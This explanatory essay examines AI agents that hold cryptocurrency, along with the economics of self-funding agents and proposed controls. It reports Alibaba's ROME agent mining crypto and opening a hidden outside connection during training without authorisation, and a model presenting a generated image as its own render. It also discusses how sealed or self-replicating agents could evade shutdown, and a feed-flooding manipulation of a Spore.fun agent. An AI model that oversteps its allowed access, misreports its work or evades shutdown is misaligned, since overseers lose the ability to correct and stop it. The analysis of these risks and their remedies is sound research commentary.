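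The recipient got about $40,000. SolanaFloor reports that he sold everything within about fifteen minutes, which would mean he received 9% of the quoted value. The constant-product formula predicts about the same percentage for someone who sells ten times as many tokens as the pool holds. Whale Alert says he sold only part of the tokens, in which case the discount was smaller.

Pash therefore exaggerates when he writes that he lost $450,000. The agent had paid for only the last $300 worth of the tokens it gave away, and it could hardly have sold them for much more than the stranger did. It may even have made money overall. As news of the mistake spread, people rushed to trade LOBSTAR, and SolanaFloor counted about $42 million in trades within 24 hours. By the end of the weekend, the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000. A gain of around $250,000 on the original funding would be about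 0.6% of that day's trading, so fees could plausibly explain most of it. Some of the balance may also have been LOBSTAR at its higher price.

Because the accident was so good for business, some traders wondered whether it was a publicity stunt. The ledger shows the transfer but not the reason for it. Pash's explanation is specific and unflattering to him, which makes it more credible, though someone staging a stunt would also have needed a convincing story.

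Lobstar Wilde then paid strangers $500 each for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone or walking up a mountain in Utah. It turned down three people who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images or search results. Nobody had to identify themselves to a bank to take part. But Pash had provided the wallet, the X account and the paid connections to other services that made these purchases possible, and he could restart the agent whenever he liked.

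A spending limit like those in commercial agent wallets would probably have prevented the transfer, but Pash had decided to give his agent money and see what it did.

### Unrequested mining in training at Alibaba

Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba developed ROME, an AI agent for writing software. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. ROME could run programs on the company's servers during training, but nobody gave it a wallet.

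*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a series of alarms early one morning. The alarms were for attempted connections from the training servers to parts of the internal network, and for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do the calculations that secure certain blockchains in return for new coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alarms kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the alarm times with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was using tools and running code.

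They found that the agent had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another incident, it had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) also describes them as two actions outside the agent's authorised task. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened the connection to mine, but *Let It Flow* does not link the connection to the mining.

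The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, meaning roughly that the agent took the actions as a means to something else. One worrying interpretation is that the model had learned that resources are useful for almost any goal, as some researchers have long predicted. The paper offers little to confirm this, since it doesn't explain how mining could have helped the agent with its tasks and quotes none of the logs that might show what the model wrote before it started. A model that has read a lot of code and tries many commands during training might also start mining without any plan for the coins.

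The description also gives no wallet address or amount. Mined coins go to whatever address the miner specifies. If ROME had made up an address or copied one from the web, it would have had no key to spend the coins. The description doesn't show that ROME ever controlled any cryptocurrency.

Ayrey and Pash wanted their agents to have money, but nobody at Alibaba had asked for the mining. It was also harder to notice than a payment, because it used processor time and electricity rather than money from a company account. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* considers whether such behaviour could be caught by recording the tools an agent uses and checking the record against a list of permitted destinations. This might have flagged the outside connection, but only if the agent had opened it with a tool that records where it connects. It would miss mining that the agent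 started from a command line. The Alibaba researchers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the model's training data.

### The four cases side by side

| | Truth Terminal | AIXBT | Lobstar Wilde | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the money come from? | A $50,000 grant, then tokens from strangers | Not documented for the stolen ether | $50,000 from Pash, then tokens from strangers and trading fees | Mining on Alibaba's processors, with no amount reported |
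| Who held the key? | Ayrey managed the wallet | The team | The agent could spend freely from a wallet Pash had set up | Unknown |
| Who approved actions? | Ayrey | Uncertain, though the team had a dashboard | Nobody approved individual payments | Nobody |
| What did it spend? | No purchases by the bot itself, but Ayrey planned to fund a team and hardware | Apart from the theft, nothing reported | Tips, and $500 each for small tasks | No money, only processor time |
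| What went wrong? | Someone hijacked Ayrey's X account | An attacker took about 55 ether | It sent about 52 million tokens by mistake | It mined and opened an outside connection without permission |

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde are the only two of the four with documented wealth, and both got almost all of it by attracting attention. Someone gave each of them $50,000 to begin with, and strangers then created a token, sent them some, and traded it. Lobstar Wilde's fees are closer to earnings than Truth Terminal's gifts, because they depended on people continuing to follow its posts. But the strangers who made the token, not the agent, chose which wallet would receive the fees.

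A person or team controlled the wallets of Truth Terminal and AIXBT. Lobstar Wilde could in practice spend from its wallet, but because Pash gave it that power. ROME may never have had a usable key. The CryptoRank article that gives the $43 million figure states that all AI agents have human-controlled wallets. This is roughly true if "controlled" means that a person set up the wallet and could have taken it away, but Lobstar Wilde is a counterexample if it means that a person approves the payments.

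Four famous cases are not a representative sample, because reporters write about a bot that gives a fortune to a beggar, not one that earns $30 a month selling data or loses the same amount. Some makers may also have given their agents more freedom than these four had without telling anyone.

Marino and Juels see early evidence of new kinds of harm in the cases of AIXBT, Lobstar Wilde and ROME. They argue that cryptocurrency could make a harmful agent hard to stop or identify, and help it recruit people who would not otherwise trust it. The two lost payments support their point that mistakes are difficult to reverse. The cases provide much less evidence about identification, since Pash and Alibaba themselves reported what had happened, and 0rxbt was answering questions about AIXBT within hours.

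They acknowledge the objection that these may be familiar blockchain problems with a new kind of user. That seems right for AIXBT, because thieves were breaking into systems and emptying wallets long before anyone connected a language model to a wallet. The objection is less convincing for ROME, where apparently no person initiated the misuse of the company's processors.

Later agents can't depend on attention for income either. Solana already had millions of meme tokens in 2024, according to Blockworks, and almost all of them were half-hearted attempts to profit from something in the news. Strangers made Lobstar Wilde rich partly because it was new and funny. A similar agent that started with the same $50,000 and made the same jokes would probably receive no more money.

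## Whether an agent can pay its own way, and who can stop it

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde became rich because strangers found them entertaining. An agent without an audience has to earn more from selling something than the agent costs to run. If it can, its operator can't stop it just by refusing to pay its bills, so it matters more who else could switch it off.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence for programs that might support themselves in this way. At Level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. At Level 3, it can also copy itself onto new machines, and at Level 4 it can rewrite its own tools and strategies as conditions change. Qu and colleagues call such agents a "near-term possibility" but acknowledge that no fully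 independent one exists yet.

### The break-even condition

To reach Level 2, an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least cover five kinds of cost:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

*R* is the agent's revenue, and E[*R*] is its expected value, the average over good and bad weeks. Inference is the cost of running the AI model. Tools are outside services the agent pays for, such as web searches. Cloud covers server rental and storage, transactions covers network fees, and retries covers money wasted on failed attempts.

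Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite the AI company MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. An agent with that income and that running cost would end the week with:

$200 − (168 hours × $1) = $32

The $32 surplus is weak evidence that an agent can pay its own way, because it combines figures from two different systems. The blogging agent dates from 2025 and M2.5 from 2026, so the agent can't have run on that model. The calculation also leaves out most other costs. The posts earned about ten cents each, and if the agent had bought just two one-cent searches per post, it would have spent another $40 and lost $8 over the week.

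The agent also depended on a platform for this income, and the platform can close an account that publishes 2,000 machine-written posts a week. Platforms usually pay in ordinary money, to an account holder they can identify. The income figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and covers a single week.

An agent can meet the break-even condition and still run out of money. Suppose it costs $168 a week to run and has one customer, who pays $2,000 every ten weeks. Its revenue averages $200 a week, which is enough to cover its costs. But it needs $1,680 to keep running until the first payment, and if it starts with $1,000 it will stop in the sixth week. A small business in this position might ask its bank for a loan, but the agent would probably have to ask its operator.

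Qu and colleagues accept that making a profit is hard now, but reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that running costs are falling. The first point is good. The second is weaker, because cheap models are available to everyone. If a blogging agent costs half as much to run next year, more people will run one, and the income per post will probably fall too.

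Qu and colleagues observe that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a meme coin. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents and blockchains, places agents that fund themselves from blockchain revenue in one of the emptiest parts of its classification. The survey presents this gap as an opportunity for developers, though it may also mean they have few working examples to learn from.

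### What agents earn in tests

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to measuring what an agent could earn from ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including 3D models, floor plans, videos, sound effects and reports. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

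In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best score may now be higher.

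These scores allow a rough test of the break-even condition. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, although a few large jobs raise this average and the median was only $200. If clients pay only for acceptable work, an agent's average income per attempt is its success rate multiplied by the price of a job:

| Agent | Success rate | Spending cap per project | Income per attempt at $600 a job | Income per attempt at $200 a job |
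|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, late 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $15 | $5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | $13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $17 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | $32 |

An agent that always spent up to its cap would lose money in every case but one, where it would break even. For the three newer models, the Center for AI Safety chose caps that most projects would not reach, so actual costs were lower, perhaps much lower. Whether any of these agents would have made a profit therefore depends on how far below its cap it usually spent.

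The table also assumes that the agent attempts every job. It would do better to take only the jobs it does well. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so an agent that specialised in sound effects might well cover its costs.

But the agent would have to tell when its work was good enough to send, and AI models are still poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when humans had accepted 6.3%. If an agent relied on that judge, around two thirds of what it delivered would disappoint the client. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a render of its crude 3D model, and a client who opened the files would presumably want a refund.

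The index leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing. It excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, and the agent doesn't have to find customers or get them to pay. The projects came from Upwork, which checks freelancers' identities, so even a capable agent would need a person's account to work there.

In more recent tests, models have done much of a job but not all of it properly. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested these two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Completing 65% of a task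 greatly helps an employee who can finish it, but an agent working alone may earn nothing for it.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in the RLI and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can replace a whole profession. This limitation matters less to whether an agent can break even, since paying for its server doesn't require replacing anyone.

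An agent that trades doesn't need to find customers. In October and November 2025, a company called Nof1 ran a contest, Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%. All six together turned $60,000 into roughly $43,000, before the cost of running the models. Each model had only one short run, so the winner may have been lucky.

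The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models could get the money and computing needed to copy themselves. In April 2025, it found that the leading models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass KYC checks. By December, two models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. AISI thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but much stronger models have appeared since.

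AI models have also exploited flaws in smart contracts during tests, but outside a test that would be theft.

None of this evidence shows an agent paying its own way for months, though it doesn't rule out that a small, cheap agent with one useful skill could do so. The RLI score rose about sixfold in eight months, so estimates of what agents can earn may soon be out of date.

### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

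An agent can cause harm without breaking even, because it can use money its operator gave it. Marino and Juels argue that access to crypto creates new kinds of AI harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme, a smart contract that pays early investors with money from later ones.

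Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that it can be very hard to stop or undo what an agent does on a blockchain. Nobody can delete the agent's contract or reverse the payments into it. Even if someone shuts the agent down, the contract may continue to attract victims.

Anonymity may prevent the victims from finding out which agent launched the contract, who operates it, or even whether an agent was involved. This makes it hard to count such cases, and therefore to decide how strict the rules for agents should be.

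They use "automaticity" to mean that a smart contract can pay people without requiring them to trust the agent. Suppose the agent offers a reward for stolen passwords. A thief might not trust an unknown program to pay, but would trust a contract that already holds the money and releases it as soon as someone supplies a working password. Honest suppliers may also sell to the agent through a contract without realising that their customer is a program.

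The argument about autonomy is strongest for contracts and for currencies such as ether. Marino and Juels acknowledge that it is weaker for stablecoins, which the issuer can freeze. They also concede that identity checks at off-ramps and the public ledger can expose an agent, that some contracts have "escape hatches", and that Ethereum once reversed a theft. They think these limits on autonomy make the harms milder, and several of their proposed defences use the same limits.

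Contracts can automate less than their examples suggest. A contract can check whether a password opens a file, but to confirm that somebody has bribed a politician it needs an oracle, a service that reports outside events to the blockchain. The criminal then has to trust the oracle. Lobstar Wilde easily recruited strangers to climb a mountain without such a contract, because they had seen that it paid people.

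Cash also offers anonymity and payments that are hard to reverse, but a program can't carry banknotes. It can send stablecoins to a thousand people overnight, so Marino and Juels are right that crypto gives software abilities that ordinary money doesn't. So far, only a few small incidents provide evidence of how often agents will use those abilities to do harm.

### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

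Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, which seems to take the opposite view. One of the industry misconceptions it lists is that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

Allen and colleagues think this claim mixes up three things. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on what one perceives and learns, without following fixed rules. Modern AI agents already have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is the ability to keep running when someone tries to interfere, as a smart contract does. A wallet provides only the third, automation, which lets the agent pay without a person approving each payment, but its operator can still switch off the server.

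The two positions are mostly compatible, because they concern different things that someone might want to stop:

| What someone wants to stop | Who can usually stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent's program | The operator, the hosting company, or the company that supplies the AI model |
| The agent's future payments | Whoever controls the key, or the issuer if the money is in stablecoins |
| A payment the agent has already made | Nobody, though an issuer may be able to freeze the tokens at their new address |
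| A smart contract the agent has launched | Nobody, unless its code includes an off switch |

Allen and colleagues write about the agent's program, while Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with the payments and contracts, which outlast the program. An operator who shuts down an agent one minute after it launches a pyramid scheme still controls the agent but is too late to stop the scheme.

Allen and colleagues write that a wallet does not make an AI system more resistant to shutdown. That is true when the operator wants to shut it down, but less clearly true for anyone else. If a known customer pays for the agent's server by card, a court can order the card company to stop the payments. If the agent pays in crypto from an address nobody can connect to a person, the court first has to find the server, and has one fewer way to do so, although the server itself is no harder to switch off.

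Allen and colleagues also assume that the operator is paying attention. An operator who loses interest, dies or forgets the password won't shut the agent down. If the agent depends on someone else's money, it stops when that money runs out, but if it earns enough to cover its costs, it keeps running. Breaking even therefore matters for control, although money alone doesn't protect an agent from anyone who can shut it down. Qu and colleagues make this last point about Level 2 agents, which somebody can still disable through their host, whatever their balance.

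The survey's summary lists unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency. But according to the survey, giving an agent a wallet is not enough to make it unstoppable.

### When the operator cannot reach the key

Some developers deliberately give up control by running an agent inside a TEE that hides the agent's key from them. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents, mostly developers and founders, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. This is good evidence of what builders hope for and worry about, but it can't show how many agents are out of their makers' control. The study's leading example, Truth Terminal, is a poor one because Ayrey managed its wallet and approved its posts.

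The builders' main motive is trust. People who put money into an agent want to know that its developer won't steal the money. One interviewee had built an agent entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and said that its developer couldn't get into its email or X account.

Ordinarily, an agent's operator can take its money, change its instructions, or stop the program. If a TEE holds the key and the code inside gives the operator no way to extract or use it, the operator can no longer take the money. The operator also can't change the instructions if the TEE protects them and accepts no updates. But the machine's owner can still stop the program by unplugging the machine, which a TEE can't prevent.

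If the key exists only inside that one machine, the agent then stops and its money is stuck. In other designs, a key management service will give the key to any TEE that proves it is running the same code, so somebody else can restart the agent with its money intact. One developer told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has stopped for good.

The operator has even less power over an agent that rents its own machines. Some networks pay people in crypto for the use of their computers, and Hu and colleagues write that an agent could run there indefinitely as long as it can pay. An agent that has $1,000 and loses $20 a week would last about fifty weeks. Anyone can also send it more money, so donations might keep a loss-making agent running.

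In practice, few agents are this self-contained. The interviewees pointed out that the AI model usually isn't on a blockchain and that agents communicate mostly on company-owned platforms. One developer said that most agents collapse when they lose their data feeds or API access. An API lets one program use another, such as a company's AI model, and the company can cut off an agent's access by closing its account.

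An agent can avoid depending on a model company by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It then has to pay for a machine powerful enough to run the model, ideally with a TEE that also covers the graphics processor, and this expense makes it harder to break even. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from several kinds of TEE, so police who seized the right computer might be able to recover the key.

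The agent could also protect itself against losing a host by making copies. In Qu and colleagues' model, a family of copies survives if it starts new ones faster than others take them down:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If hosts remove four copies a week, the family has to start more than four working copies a week, and each one adds to its costs. The formula understates the risk to the agent because takedowns rarely happen one at a time. Once a host has identified one copy, it can easily recognise others that run the same code and buy servers in the same way, and it could remove fifty in an afternoon by banning that pattern.

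Hu and colleagues call the central problem a governance dilemma. Sealing an agent protects its users from a dishonest developer, but it also prevents anyone from correcting the mistakes its language model makes. Their interviews include an example from Spore.fun, a platform on which agents issue tokens and produce new agents. Attackers filled one agent's social media feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent mistook the token for its own. The operator of an unsealed agent could correct this by editing the agent's memory.

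A developer can build in an off switch, but if the developer controls it, users have to trust the developer again. Spore.fun tried an automatic switch, where the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. No person can abuse this switch, but it removes unpopular agents rather than harmful ones, so an agent that ran a successful scam would stay on.

A better compromise might be a switch that can stop payments but can't redirect them. Several people could hold it jointly, so that, for example, three out of five must agree to freeze the agent. They couldn't steal the money, which was the users' original worry, but they could still freeze an agent for bad reasons or fail to respond in time. One interviewee proposed something similar, a group that could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it.

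Giving up control doesn't clearly free the developer from responsibility. One interviewee's team had not launched the token connected with its agent, but assumed that keeping the agent running made the team legally responsible. Hu and colleagues consider liability unresolved when nobody can stop the agent. The developer, the owners of the machines, and the holders of a related token could all be liable. A developer who built an agent to be unstoppable would have trouble convincing a court that they weren't responsible for the harm it did.

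### How well the proposed remedies work

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that blockchain does not make agents trustworthy, and that they still need wallet policies, logs and controls outside the blockchain. Marino and Juels want researchers to study several such measures. How well each works depends a lot on whether the agent's operator wants it to.

Spending limits are the easiest control to apply, and they work without anyone watching. But they apply to a wallet, not to an agent. If a wallet has a limit of $20 a day but no list of approved recipients, the agent can send $600 a month to another address where no limit applies. A list of recipients prevents this, but it also keeps the agent from buying from new suppliers. An operator who wants the agent to do harm will not set a limit.

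Requiring a human signature gives stronger protection, because the agent can't pay without a second key that it doesn't have. But at 30 seconds each, a person would need more than eight hours to approve a thousand payments. A wallet could instead require the second signature only above $50, which would let a one-cent purchase through without approval and still catch most expensive mistakes.

People who approve hundreds of requests also stop reading them. Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might trick people into approving payments without checking them properly. They suggest that crypto platforms could require proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a mobile app, when a transaction looks unusual. This would confirm that a person approved the payment, though they might not have understood it.

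Monitoring could reach agents whose operators don't cooperate. Marino and Juels propose watching the known accounts of agents for harmful activity and looking for signs of agents elsewhere on the blockchain. The second task is much harder, since an agent's transactions look like those of any other software. Suppose that one in a thousand accounts belongs to a harmful agent, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of innocent accounts. Among 100,000 accounts:

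| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 100 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 99,900 | 999 |

More than nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent. The detector would still help in choosing which accounts to investigate, but an exchange or issuer that froze every flagged account would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

A register of agents would make monitoring easier. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal called "Know Your Agent", under which each agent has an identity and a reputation that suffers if it misbehaves. But a new agent costs almost nothing to create, so one with a bad reputation can start again under another name. The proposal would work better if newcomers had to put down a deposit or name a responsible person, though naming someone would bring back the identity check.

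Marino and Juels also want developers to test agents before release. If an agent will have access to crypto, they propose checking whether it tends to misuse it, for example by launching scams. They would test all other agents for the ability to learn to use crypto by themselves. They would also treat the ability to access crypto as a dangerous capability in itself, the term AI developers use for skills that could enable great harm.

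Calling an agent dangerous because it can create a cryptocurrency wallet seems too broad. Free software can create one in a fraction of a second, so the label would apply to almost any agent that can run code and wouldn't help anyone decide which agents to worry about. It would be more informative to test whether an agent can earn more than it spends, pass an identity check that it shouldn't pass, or keep a copy of itself running for a month.

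Testing before release also works best for models that stay on a company's servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can retrain it, and the developer can't recall it. Even if nobody has changed the model, a test covers only the tools and instructions that the testers tried. Lobstar Wilde's mistake involved a crash, a lost balance and a stranger's story about a lobster, a combination that testers would have been unlikely to think of.

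Other proposals would put controls on the blockchain. Marino and Juels suggest reversible transactions and off switches in the smart contracts that agents launch. They would apply these only to agents, because they expect the crypto community to reject general controls. But the network can't identify which transactions come from agents, so an agent or operator could avoid the rule by not declaring itself. Suppliers would also lose the protection that irreversible payments give them.

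Qu and colleagues focus more on the places where agents operate. They suggest that governments and companies look for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing, and use captchas or human checks for sensitive services. Unlike controls in the wallet, these measures don't need the operator's help. Every agent has to run on a computer somewhere, but a host that accepts anonymous crypto payments may not want to look for these patterns. Captchas will also hinder the many harmless programs that x402 sellers want as customers.

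They also discuss using the agent's own assets to pay for the harm it causes, for instance by freezing them or by requiring insurance or a bond. The law could treat the agent as a legal person for this limited purpose. They worry that full personhood would let people hide behind their agents, so they would still hold liable anyone who substantially helps to deploy an agent or profits from it, especially without the required safeguards. A $10,000 bond would at least give victims something to claim, but somebody has to demand it before the agent starts work. An agent with its own key, an anonymous host and suppliers that take stablecoins may never deal with anyone who does.
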